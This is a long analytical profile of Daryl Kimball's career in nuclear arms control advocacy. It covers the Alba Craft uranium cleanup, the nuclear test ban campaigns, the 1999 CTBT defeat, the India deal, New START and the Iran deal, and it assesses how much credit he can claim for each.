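# Daryl Kimball: his career in nuclear arms control and his leadership of the Arms Control Association

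## Who Daryl Kimball is and how he came to arms control

Daryl G. Kimball is an American campaigner on nuclear weapons policy. Since September 2001 he has been executive director of the Arms Control Association, a small membership organisation in Washington that does research, lobbies governments and publishes a monthly journal, *Arms Control Today*. He has worked on nuclear policy in Washington since 1989. In that time the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals, but the treaties behind those cuts later ended. The last, New START, a 2010 agreement that capped the two countries' deployed strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Kimball spent all of those years outside government, so his career is a useful case for studying how much an advocate can influence nuclear policy without holding office, and how to judge that influence.

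Arms control means limits on weapons that states agree on or impose on themselves to reduce the risk or damage of war. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. Disarmament is the reduction and eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article VI commits the members to pursue disarmament negotiations. The members agreed in May 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, as Topol reported in *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995). The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids all nuclear test explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It is still not in force because every state on a fixed list must ratify it first.

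When Kimball took over the Association, some people told him to rename it the Non-Proliferation Association because George W. Bush's administration had so little interest in arms control. He refused because he considers nonproliferation and disarmament parts of arms control. He told the story to the researcher Michal Onderco in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Daryl Kimball* (2023), an oral history of his career. Kimball wants to eliminate nuclear weapons, but he also works with arms control supporters who want limits because they think limits make deterrence, the prevention of attack by the threat of retaliation, safer.

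### From Ohio to Washington

Kimball grew up in Oxford, Ohio, the home of Miami University, in a family that discussed the arms race at dinner. His father, a historian at the university, taught courses on the Cold War and nuclear weapons. In 1980 and 1981, his mother went from county to county organising for the Nuclear Freeze, a campaign for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons.

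At Miami University, Kimball organised a chapter of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War and campaigned for divestment from apartheid South Africa. He studied political science and diplomacy rather than nuclear weapons, graduated in 1986, and began a doctoral programme in comparative politics at Tulane University, with an interest in the spread of democracy in Latin America. He grew, in his words, "a little disillusioned" with the programme. In the spring of 1989 he heard about the Herbert Scoville Peace Fellowship, which gives newcomers a start in Washington's arms control organisations. He won a place and left Tulane.

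Kimball went to Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), one of the main disarmament groups of the 1980s, on a Scoville Fellowship and stayed until 1997, first as associate director for policy and later as director of security programmes. In a testimonial on the fellowship's *Daryl Kimball* page, he calls the award a turning point and doubts he would otherwise be in Washington. From 1997 to 2001 he ran the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, an alliance of 17 organisations that lobbied for the CTBT and deeper cuts in nuclear stockpiles, and against a national missile defence. He then succeeded Spurgeon Keeny, who had directed the Arms Control Association since 1985.

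Kimball is still the Association's executive director. Thomas Countryman, the retired diplomat who chairs its board, marked Kimball's 25 years in the post in September with *Honoring 25 Years on the Arms Control Front Lines* (2026). Kimball's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) opened the December issue of the Association's journal. In it he calls the November summit of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents in Shenzhen "a missed opportunity" and asks those three states, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces.

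The posts and dates of Kimball's career are well supported. His official biography, the Arms Control Association's *Daryl G. Kimball, Executive Director*, and the Association's notice of his appointment, *Keeny Retires; Kimball New ACA Director*, both give eight years at PSR and then four at the Coalition. The biography is much weaker evidence of what he achieved, because his employer wrote it and the wording has changed over time. An older version on Just Security's *Daryl G. Kimball* page says he "helped spearhead" the non-governmental campaigns against nuclear testing in the 1990s, while the Association's page now says he "spearheaded" them.

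Kimball's recollections are the best evidence of his motives but are less reliable on detail. He told Onderco he was talking off the top of his head, and at one point he named SALT II, a 1979 treaty, while discussing what the Clinton administration had left undone. Colleagues can confirm that he led a piece of work, but Countryman was writing a tribute and chairs the board of the organisation Kimball runs. Only records from people with no stake in his reputation can show what came of the work. Such records exist for one early episode in his hometown.

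### Weapons plants and a uranium shop

Kimball's first job at PSR concerned the damage that making and testing nuclear weapons had done to health and the environment. One of the weapons plants, the Feed Materials Production Center, processed uranium at Fernald, about 18 miles northwest of Cincinnati and not far from Oxford. In 1984 a federal investigation found that the plant was releasing dangerous levels of uranium dust and gases into surrounding communities, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Uranium Plant Screening Shows Improved Survival, Overall Health* (2007). Kimball cites the plant as one reason he got involved.

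In 1988, before Kimball arrived, Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) began reviewing the Department of Energy's research on the health of its nuclear workers, because no overall evaluation of that research had ever been made public. The resulting review, *Dead reckoning* (Geiger and Rush, 1992), reported that more than half a million people had worked in the weapons industry, some exposed to high doses of radiation and many more to low ones. It concluded that scientists knew far less about the risks than they should have learned from so much experience, and less still about the people who lived near the plants. Kimball was not an author. At PSR he did lobbying, press work and public campaigns, along with research projects on the weapons complex.

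He connects all this to arms control because a country that cannot run its weapons plants cannot build more warheads. By his account, the 1986 Chernobyl accident made Americans worry about contamination and worker safety at their own plants, which led to the shutdown of Rocky Flats, Savannah River, Hanford and Fernald. By the early 1990s the United States could not produce more nuclear weapons, and he thinks this helped end the arms race. He expects believers in deterrence to disagree. The claim is hard to test because the Cold War was ending in the same years, and demand for new warheads was falling with it. He cannot have contributed much to Fernald's closure, because the plant closed in 1989, the year he arrived in Washington.

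According to the Association's biography, Kimball's work helped "to expose and accelerate the cleanup" of an unnamed weapons production site in Oxford, Ohio. The site was the Alba Craft Laboratory, a machine shop on West Rose Avenue in the middle of town. Readers could easily mistake it for Fernald, the only site Kimball mentions in the oral history. National Lead of Ohio, the company that ran Fernald, subcontracted uranium work to Alba Craft. The university's student newspaper, The Miami Student, covered the story in *Alba Craft*.

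The Department of Energy's 2024 fact sheet, *Oxford, Ohio, Site*, gives the official account. From October 1952 to February 1957, the shop drilled and turned natural uranium metal for the government's reactors at Savannah River and Hanford. The department estimates the total at several hundred tons. Staff then cleaned the building and swept or washed much of the radioactive material out the back door. Limits on leftover contamination later became stricter. Oak Ridge National Laboratory surveyed the site for the department in July and September 1992 and found uranium above the new limits inside and outside the building.

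Kimball learned of the Oxford site by accident in March 1993, when a department official was listing for him the places in the department's cleanup programme for old contractor sites. He called his mother, Linda Musmeci-Kimball, who had co-founded a local peace group, and pressed the department for an early copy of the survey report. The building was by then an embroidery shop. Within the month her group took the matter to the city council, and it then joined council members in lobbying the offices of Senator John Glenn and Congressman John Boehner.

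"Expose" is a fair word for this, though the department had found the contamination itself and, early in 1992, had told several city officials and the building's owners that the site might need a cleanup within the next 15 years. The public did not know, and the council members who did were unaware of the scale of the problem. Musmeci-Kimball wrote in 1994 that she was not sure how many more months the data would have taken to reach anyone in Oxford without her son's persistence. She is not a neutral witness, but her claim is modest because she credits him with speeding up the disclosure only by months.

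It is harder to judge whether the campaign did "accelerate" the cleanup. The campaigners feared a wait until 2008. The Department of Energy's *Certification of the Radiological Condition of the Alba Craft Site in Oxford* (1996) dates the work from August 1994 to January 1995. Crews demolished the building in October 1994, and the department sent about 2,800 cubic yards of contaminated soil and debris to Utah. The department's *Oxford FUSRAP Site Certification Summary* (2023) reports that samples from the ground where the building had stood contained between 2.2 and 25.6 picocuries of uranium per gram, against a limit of 35. The cleanup may therefore have come as much as 13 years early. But 15 years was an outer limit, not a schedule, and nobody can know when the department would have cleaned up the Oxford site without the campaign.

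The department says it tore the building down because of contamination and the building's poor condition. It had put the site on its cleanup list because of the 1992 survey (in 1992 according to the certification, in March 1993 according to the fact sheet), so the campaign did not cause the listing. But the campaigners could affect how soon the site was cleaned up. Glenn, Boehner and a senior department official all promised to speed things up, which suggests that pressure mattered. Most of it came from Musmeci-Kimball, her group and the city. Kimball's contribution was to notice the name on the list, get the data and tell the people who could use them.

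Countryman also credits Kimball's mother with the cleanup campaign, but he writes of uranium enrichment, whereas Alba Craft machined natural uranium and did not enrich it. He also describes the campaign as part of what inspired Kimball to enter the field. If he means Alba Craft, he has the order wrong, because Kimball had been at PSR for more than three years when he first heard of Alba Craft.

### Four tests, and a warning about credit

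The effects of lobbying on treaties are harder to measure than uranium in soil. When Onderco asked how anyone can know whether such work has had an effect, Kimball said he asks whether an outcome reduces the role of nuclear weapons in states' policies, reduces their number, prevents the spread of the weapons and the technology behind them, or makes their use, or threats to use them, less likely. He counts an outcome as a success if it contributes to one of these goals.

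Kimball judges treaties more by their results than by their legal form. In 2023 he considered the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for states that join it, a negotiating success and thought it had strengthened the taboo against nuclear threats. But he pointed out that it had not eliminated a single weapon, because no nuclear-armed state had joined. He called the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty an "incredible success" even though it had never entered into force, because no country was then conducting nuclear test explosions.

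Onderco raised a good objection to the fourth test, which is about nuclear use. An officer in a missile silo could say that he too is preventing nuclear war, by deterring it. Kimball allowed that one could argue this for the length of the officer's posting, but he thinks in terms of 20 and 50 years, and over that span he expects deterrence to fail. His answer depends on that forecast, and someone who doubts it can accept the goal of preventing nuclear use and still conclude that a smaller role for nuclear weapons makes war more likely. The tests are also less neutral than they look, because the first two rest on Kimball's own view that the weapons are more of a liability than an asset.

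The tests also cannot show who brought about a result. Kimball told Onderco that every victory has "1000 fathers and mothers", and that people in his line of work have to be careful about taking credit for a policymaker's decision or a reporter's story.

Elsewhere in the interview, he argues that the main gains around the end of the Cold War would not have happened without public pressure, though he does not say that pressure was enough by itself. He holds national leaders primarily responsible for the later setbacks. This explanation makes it hard to fault advocates like him, because it credits public pressure for successes and blames leaders for failures. But he also thinks that disarmament groups could have done much more from the late 1990s on, and that they do best when they work together on a few shared goals instead of running many separate campaigns.

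His strongest case for outside influence is narrower. He argues that some outcomes depend on one decision at one moment, when a push of three or four degrees can change the result. He had in mind the campaign to end nuclear testing. One can at least check this kind of claim by asking who made the decision, when, and what the advocates had been doing just before.

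## Ending nuclear test explosions: the campaign from 1991 to 2026

At least eight states have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, and the United States carried out about half of them. Testing shows whether a new warhead design works, so a ban makes new weapons harder to develop.

### The 1992 law

The halt to nuclear testing began in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union conducted most of its tests. In February 1989 an underground explosion at the Semipalatinsk site vented into the air, and the protests that followed forced the site to close, as the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel recounts in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). Testing moved to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, but protests abroad helped limit it to one more explosion, in October 1990. A year later Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year test moratorium, which Boris Yeltsin extended.

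American campaigners had wanted a joint halt to testing since 1985, when Gorbachev first suspended Soviet tests. In *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (2025), David Cortright describes a petition that gathered more than a million signatures in three months, and mass civil disobedience at the Nevada test site. The House voted in 1986, 1987 and 1988 to cut off money for most tests, but the Senate refused each time. This was all before Kimball reached Washington in August 1989.

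The Soviet halt to testing in 1991 gave the campaign another chance. Members of both parties introduced a bill for a one-year US moratorium, and the House passed it 237 to 167 in June 1992. Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat who had joined the Nevada protests, helped lead the effort. In the Senate, Mark Hatfield, a liberal Republican from Oregon, and George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, needed support from more conservative senators. They recruited James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and rewrote the bill.

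The new version cut the halt from a year to nine months. It then allowed up to 15 tests, for specific safety and reliability problems, before 30 September 1996. After that date the United States could not test again unless another nation did. Early drafts had said "Russia" instead of "another nation", according to *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium*, a 2016 memoir by Thomas Graham, a former official of the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which negotiated arms control treaties. The sponsors widened the wording as a concession to the White House, which hoped a Chinese test would release the United States from the ban. The Senate passed the bill 68 to 26 in August.

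President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure. Its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with money for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he signed it on 2 October 1992, a month before the election. The Senate majority was large enough to override a veto, but supporters won only 237 of the 404 votes cast in the House in June (59 per cent), short of the two-thirds needed, although Cortright calls the majority in Congress veto-proof. The Texas money probably mattered a good deal in Bush's decision to sign.

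Kimball told the Wilson Center that PSR built support through both grassroots lobbying, which gets voters to press their own representatives, and direct lobbying of members of Congress and their staff. Cortright also credits disarmament and religious groups with mobilising constituents across the country. But legislators worked out the compromises that won over the Senate. The activists' contribution is clearer in the years before, when they helped keep the test ban on the House's agenda while it repeatedly failed in the Senate.

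### One kiloton, four pounds or zero

The nine-month moratorium ran out in the summer of 1993, so Bill Clinton had to decide early in his presidency whether to extend it. In February, White House staff circulated the idea of a treaty that would still allow explosions of up to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, arguing that nobody could reliably verify a ban on smaller ones. No agency wanted to extend the moratorium, and the national security agencies all wanted to carry out the 15 permitted tests first.

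Graham, who had become acting head of his agency because its political appointees had left, objected to both ideas. The NPT was up for extension in 1995, and its members without nuclear weapons saw a test ban as proof that the nuclear powers meant to keep their side of the bargain. They would not regard a treaty that allowed tests below one kiloton as a ban. He also thought the tests had little purpose, because most were meant for new safety devices that would have cost around $6 billion and that the military did not want to buy.

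By March the Pentagon was moving towards a ban with no threshold but an exemption for experiments yielding the equivalent of up to four pounds of TNT. Cabinet officials agreed on this approach in May. In 1995 Clinton chose the zero-yield standard, which removed the exemption.

The one-kiloton rule allows a laboratory to explode a device with a yield equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, but the four-pound and zero-yield rules forbid it. An experiment that releases nuclear energy equivalent to only two pounds of TNT is allowed under both the one-kiloton and four-pound rules. The zero-yield rule still forbids it, because even this small release comes from a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under zero-yield, the laboratory can go no further than a subcritical experiment, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction.

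The limits in the first two rules, one kiloton and four pounds, differ by a factor of roughly half a million, and this difference matters most to weapons designers. Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* in December 1999 that tests below a few hundred tons cannot adequately assess a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon. A 500-ton test might therefore have been useful, and a one-kiloton limit would have permitted it. The military difference between four pounds and zero is much smaller. A 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found that such tiny explosions taught designers little about new types of weapon. The zero-yield rule had the diplomatic advantage of avoiding arguments over permitted explosions. But it also forbids explosions too small to detect reliably, and opponents of the treaty have used this against it ever since.

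Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, was decisive in extending the moratorium. Her staff expected her to approve the 15 tests, but she called a meeting to examine the case for them. Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons expert from the Livermore laboratory, attended, and both doubted the technical arguments for testing. Von Hippel recalls that the director of the Sandia laboratory then suggested the laboratories could accept a halt if the government paid them as much for not testing as for testing. This was the origin of the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains warheads through inspections, experiments and computer simulation.

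In cabinet-level meetings in May, the secretaries of state and defense argued that Congress had agreed to 15 tests and the government should carry them out. O'Leary asked for two weeks to study the question, then sided with Graham and the president's science adviser. Clinton extended the moratorium on 3 July 1993, on condition that no other country tested. China tested that October, but Clinton's advisers had expected this and had already agreed to continue the moratorium.

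### Who led the campaign

Kimball's official biography says he "spearheaded" the non-governmental efforts behind the 1992 law, the 1993 extension and the zero-yield standard. The 1993 decision is a good test of that claim because it was the sort of single decision that Kimball thinks a small push can change, and because two people involved in it have described what happened.

Graham credits officials and names no advocacy group. Von Hippel mentions Kimball only in an endnote, as a source on the Senate's later debate. His article appeared in *Arms Control Today*, which Kimball publishes, so hostility probably doesn't explain the omission. Von Hippel describes two outsiders who influenced O'Leary, himself and Kidder. Von Hippel thinks he may have been invited because Daniel Ellsberg, then an arms control activist in Washington, had passed an anti-testing memo to incoming officials.

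Both men were describing meetings inside the government, where a lobbyist's work would be hard to see. Kimball says there was a campaign to persuade Clinton to extend the moratorium. According to Graham, Clinton's national security adviser consulted senior members of Congress, including Exon, before Clinton decided, and received assurances of support. The campaign may have influenced those members. But Cortright does not name Kimball or PSR either, even though he wrote specifically about activism. In his 1999 article, Kimball says the JASON study informed Clinton's zero-yield decision and does not mention lobbying.

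The evidence therefore supports a weaker phrase, "helped lobby", from the author's note to Kimball's 2009 article *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In his remarks to the Russian Valdai forum on 10 September, published by the Arms Control Association as *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball himself says that the treaty has "many, many authors" and that he is proud to have played a part.

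### The Senate defeat of 1999

Kimball's role in the campaign's worst defeat is much easier to establish. Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997, where it needed 67 votes for approval. Kimball's job at the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers was to organise support for ratification. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted two unrelated sets of agreements, on missile defence and climate change.

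Before the Senate rejected the treaty, the campaigners advised Clinton to appoint a senior full-time coordinator and to take the case to the public. Kimball lists their letters to Clinton or his cabinet, from May 1997, March 1998, and January and June 1999, in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (1999). Clinton had appointed a coordinator for the expansion of NATO but never appointed one for the test ban.

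In the summer of 1999 the campaigners and Senator Byron Dorgan, a Democrat, tried to break the deadlock. In July all 45 Democratic senators asked for hearings, and in September Dorgan threatened to hold up Senate business. Meanwhile the Republican senator Jon Kyl and James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, were lobbying Republicans against the treaty. By 14 September, according to Kyl, they had the 34 votes needed to block it. On 22 September the Democratic leaders and Clinton's national security adviser discussed the risk that Trent Lott, the majority leader, would call a quick vote. They thought it unlikely and went ahead with a resolution asking for a vote by the end of March 2000. A week later Lott proposed a quick vote. The Democrats rejected his first offer, but on 1 October they accepted a vote as early as 12 October.

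That left time for three days of hearings, compared with 23 days in committee for a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The test ban treaty's supporters had estimated that they needed about 15 of the 20 to 25 undecided senators. Only four Republicans voted for it, and on 13 October the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, 19 short of the required 67. Kimball's December article gives the shortfall as 16. The day before the vote, 62 senators had asked to postpone it, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a handful of conservatives refused.

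In 2023 Kimball said his coalition had known the votes were not there and had told both the senators and the administration. His 1999 articles partly support this. In them he gave the estimate of the missing votes and reported that campaigners criticised Lott's first offer as a "rush to judgement", but he recorded no explicit warning that the treaty would lose. He also admitted that pressure from Dorgan and the campaigners "precipitated" Lott's move, which came before the campaign had the votes to win. Lott made the same point in his own defence, as the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* reported at the time, saying the Democrats had demanded a vote and then complained when they got one.

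Kimball's account of who accepted the offer has also changed. In 1999 and 2009, he wrote that the Democratic leaders accepted it together, in consultation with the White House. They feared that without a vote in 1999 the treaty would wait until at least 2001, and that delay could do as much harm as defeat. In 2023, he said "I think it was Joe Biden" who agreed to the vote, for political purposes, and described Biden as chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Helms was the chairman, and Biden was the committee's senior Democrat. Kimball may have remembered Biden because he defended the leaders' reasoning in public. The earlier articles are more reliable, because Kimball wrote the first of them within weeks of the vote and cited press reports and letters.

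Both articles blame the defeat on the supporters' political miscalculations, party hostility, Clinton's weak campaign and senators' unfamiliarity with the issues. Lott insisted that the treaty had lost on its substance. One of his and Kyl's two main arguments was that other states could cheat with small tests while the United States obeyed the rules. Kimball replied that monitoring needs to catch only tests large enough to matter militarily.

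Their other argument was about reliability. Lott and Kyl said that a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that testing had uncovered three-quarters of those problems. Kimball answered with a 1996 study by the weapons laboratories. It found that nuclear tests had revealed less than 1 per cent of some 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993, and that inspections had revealed the rest. The study is strong evidence that defects can be found without nuclear tests, but it does not show that engineers can always confirm a repair without one. Kimball relied on expert judgement for that, including a letter from the three laboratory directors, who said they were confident in a fully funded stewardship programme but could never guarantee that it would succeed.

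The timing supports Kimball's diagnosis, since Kyl had his 34 votes three weeks before the hearings began. The letter asking for a postponement also supports it, since prominent Republicans signed it and then voted no. But the treaty's later history supports Lott more than Kimball expected. In 2009, with about 60 Democratic votes in the Senate and a president who supported the treaty, Kimball wrote that the next 12 to 18 months might be the best chance in a generation, but no vote followed. *Correcting the Most Serious Mistake* (2022) found that the arguments on both sides had barely changed since 1999 and that Republicans still called the treaty unverifiable. A better schedule might have avoided the defeat, but it probably would not have produced 67 votes.

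The defeat also complicates Kimball's view that groups succeed when they unite behind one goal. He argues that no organisation can persuade enough voters or politicians by itself, and his examples of success include the campaign against testing and the push to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. He thinks the movement weakened after 1999 as groups turned to terrorism, Iraq and other issues. But in 1999 the groups were united in Kimball's coalition, about 120 newspaper editorials backed the treaty, and 82 per cent of Americans supported it in a June poll. Unlike the 1992 campaign, they lacked the support of the Senate majority leader, who controlled the Senate's schedule.

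### New threats to test

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and North Korea was the last country to test openly, in 2017. In May 2020, the first Trump administration discussed using a "rapid test" to pressure Russia and China. In *Nuclear Testing, Never Again* (2020), Kimball argued that other countries had more to gain from testing than the United States, which had spent billions learning to maintain its weapons without it. He asked Congress to ban spending on tests.

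In October 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear, because the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and some people took the order to refer to missiles, as Lewis and Stein discussed in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025). Trump then said on television that other countries were testing and the United States would too. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there were no plans for nuclear explosions "at this time". Vladimir Putin said Russia would test if the United States did.

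Russia and China deny Trump's accusation, Lederer reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, defends the accusation in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (2025). Early in 2026 the US government made a more specific charge, that China had set off a very low-yield nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Kimball responded on 9 October at a briefing during the United Nations General Assembly, in remarks the Arms Control Association also published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026). He said the data from the treaty's monitoring network and from civilian seismic stations were inconclusive, and that even if China had tested, "two nuclear wrongs don't make a right".

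This is the verification problem that Kyl and others raised in 1999. Kimball's old answer, that such small explosions have little military value, may still be correct, but an accusation that nobody can confirm or disprove can give a government a reason to resume testing. His stronger argument is that if the United States tested, other countries would probably follow and learn more from testing than it would. The specialists in Losey's *Experts* (2025), a report for Defense News, share this view.

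In September 2026 Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. It is hard to say how much campaigners contributed to the lack of action, because Nevada politicians also oppose testing in their state and Cortright estimates that preparing the site there could take 18 months or more.

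The CTBT turned 30 that month with 188 signatories. It cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty is in force, its members cannot demand the short-notice inspections that might settle a dispute like the one over Lop Nur.

Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime. The Arms Control Association and other groups proposed this in 2005, and some governments dismissed it as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency that maintains the country's warheads, suggested a version in which the United States, Russia and China would bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments.

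## Running the Arms Control Association and campaigning on nuclear agreements

Kimball moved to the Arms Control Association less than two years after the Senate rejected the test ban treaty. The Association began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Under Kimball, it has had 12 to 15 staff.

In his Wilson Center interview, Kimball contrasted the Association with larger institutions such as Carnegie and Brookings, which each have a handful of nuclear specialists who mostly write and speak for themselves. His whole staff works on weapons policy, and the Association takes positions, lobbies for them and looks for allies. The staff also write news reports for the journal every month, which he thinks builds their expertise. He calls the Association a "bridging organization" because it deals with grassroots activists in Nevada as well as members of Congress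 and European governments.

### Losing the funders

Kimball started at the Arms Control Association at the end of August 2001. The September 11 attacks came within weeks, and the security debate in Washington turned to terrorism. At about the same time, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, then the biggest funder of arms control groups, decided to dissolve. The Association would lose a third of its budget within a year.

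The advice to rename the Association came at this time. It made some financial sense because foundations were losing interest in the field, but Kimball kept the name and the focus on arms control.

The choice left the Association dependent on a shrinking group of donors. The Ford Foundation had left the field by 2005. The MacArthur Foundation recognised the Association in 2011 for an impact "disproportionate to its small size", according to the Association's biography of Kimball. Kimball says the foundation suddenly decided to pull out of the field in 2022.

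Tax filings on ProPublica's *Arms Control Association* page show revenue of $1,588,444 and expenses of $1,816,177 in the year to June 2024. The following year, the latest on file, revenue fell to $1,490,547 and expenses to $1,689,329. Contributions made up 88 per cent of that year's revenue.

The Association has now run a deficit four years in a row, and the last two were each about $200,000 or more. A single deficit would mean little, because foundations often promise several years of money at once and charities usually record it all in the first year. For example, the Association lost $421,528 in the year to June 2015, right after a surplus of $345,905. In June 2025 it had net assets of $1.3 million, equal to about nine months of spending.

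Onderco told Kimball about someone who would not put a billion dollars into nuclear arms control because the field had achieved so little. Kimball replied that underfunding was one reason it had achieved less in the previous 20 years. He also claimed that nuclear groups get more for each dollar than groups working on problems such as climate change, but he gave no figures, and the two are hard to compare on a common measure. The Association's own campaigns are a better guide to what its donors paid for. According to his official biography, Kimball led the Association's work on three major agreements.

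### Against the India deal

In July 2005 George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan to open civil nuclear trade between their countries. India had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998 and had never joined the NPT. American law and the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 governments that coordinated their export controls, ruled out most nuclear sales to such a country unless it accepted international inspections at all its nuclear sites. India offered to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors.

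Kimball wanted Congress and the suppliers to refuse the exemption or attach strict conditions to it. He argued that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons, and that India would gain trade benefits other countries had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons. The Association published critiques, lobbied Congress and organised joint letters with experts and groups abroad. The suppliers decide by consensus, so any one of their governments could have stopped the deal.

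The suppliers' decision in Vienna in September 2008 was therefore the kind that Kimball thinks a small push can change. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tougher conditions but gave way on 6 September under heavy American pressure. Congress then approved the agreement by wide margins, 298 to 117 in the House later that month and 86 to 13 in the Senate on 1 October.

Supporters of the U.S.-India nuclear deal had a serious case. India had not sold weapons technology to other states, and it was never going to join the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons. Inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting a few. The Bush administration also wanted India as a partner as China's power grew. Kimball countered that partial inspections do little to limit an arsenal, because the other eight reactors could still make plutonium for bombs.

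India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and no country has left the NPT because of the exemption, so the worst fears about the deal have not come true. But India never agreed to stop making fissile material for weapons, and no American company has completed a reactor there.

### For New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, as Kimball recalled in *On Nuclear Disarmament* (2026). Like the test ban treaty, it needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The Association tried to help find Republican votes by giving briefings, publishing rebuttals and working with other groups.

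On 22 December 2010 the Senate approved the New START treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Unlike in 1999, the campaigners had a White House that lobbied senators for months, the backing of military leaders and Republican former secretaries of state, and a Democratic majority leader who controlled the schedule. Obama also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. By Kimball's own tests the result was mixed, because the treaty reduced the number of deployed weapons but the spending promised to secure its ratification helped to keep such weapons in service.

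The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, and in the autumn of 2020 advocacy groups lobbied Congress to support extending it. A new coalition of about 250 physicists contacted congressional offices some 400 times, according to *Once More Into the Breach* (2021), by the coalition's founders, Mian, Prager and von Hippel. They consider the effort a success, but the extension did not need a vote in Congress. Joe Biden had promised as a candidate to extend the treaty, and he and Vladimir Putin agreed to do so days before the deadline.

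New START did not allow a second extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The Association tried to build pressure at home and abroad for the United States to accept. On 9 October it briefed more than 50 delegates at the United Nations, and on 21 October Austria released a statement by 33 states in support of US-Russian arms control. Kimball told supporters in an email that countries without nuclear weapons were "responding". The timing is consistent with the briefing having prompted the statement, but many of those states have asked for the same thing for decades. The Association also asked its supporters to act when the treaty had 100 days left, and again at 50. Donald Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

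Some analysts, including Schneider in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026), thought he was right. The most forceful argument for this view is that arms control binds only the countries that comply. Weaver argued in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* (2026) that Russia has violated at least nine arms control agreements under Putin. The United States also could not check whether Russia was keeping to the New START limits, because on-site inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

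The other objection concerns China. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (2026), Kroenig and Marine write that China could have 1,500 warheads by 2035, and they consider agreements between Washington and Moscow alone inadequate.

Kimball argued in *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START*, a commentary from February, that deploying more weapons will not make anyone safer. He wants the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China. The five NPT nuclear powers have different forces and strategies, and he thinks a negotiation among all of them could become an excuse for doing nothing. He proposes that, in the meantime, all five freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers.

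The freeze partly answers Weaver, because missile silos, submarines and bombers are far easier to count by satellite than the warheads inside a missile. But the United States and Russia could still each add hundreds of warheads to their existing missiles and bombers without building new launchers. The Association has since asked the nuclear powers to rule this out as well, though that promise would be much harder to verify.

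### For the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept close inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The Association had followed the negotiations in a regular newsletter. In August it released a statement supporting the deal from more than 70 nonproliferation specialists, while opponents lobbied Congress to reject it.

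Kimball's side needed fewer votes this time, because the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty and did not require 67 votes in the Senate. Under a law passed in spring 2015, Congress had to vote to stop the deal, and 41 senators could block that vote. On 10 September the opponents got 58 votes, two short of the 60 they needed, and the deal went ahead.

This weakness became clear in May 2018, when Trump withdrew from the agreement without needing anyone's consent. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By mid-June the two sides were preparing to sign a memorandum to end the war, with 60 days of nuclear talks to follow. In its newsletter that month, *What the NPT RevCon Tells Us About the Nuclear Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Association called the war "a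 massive strategic blunder". The contents page for the December issue of its journal lists the headline "Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks".

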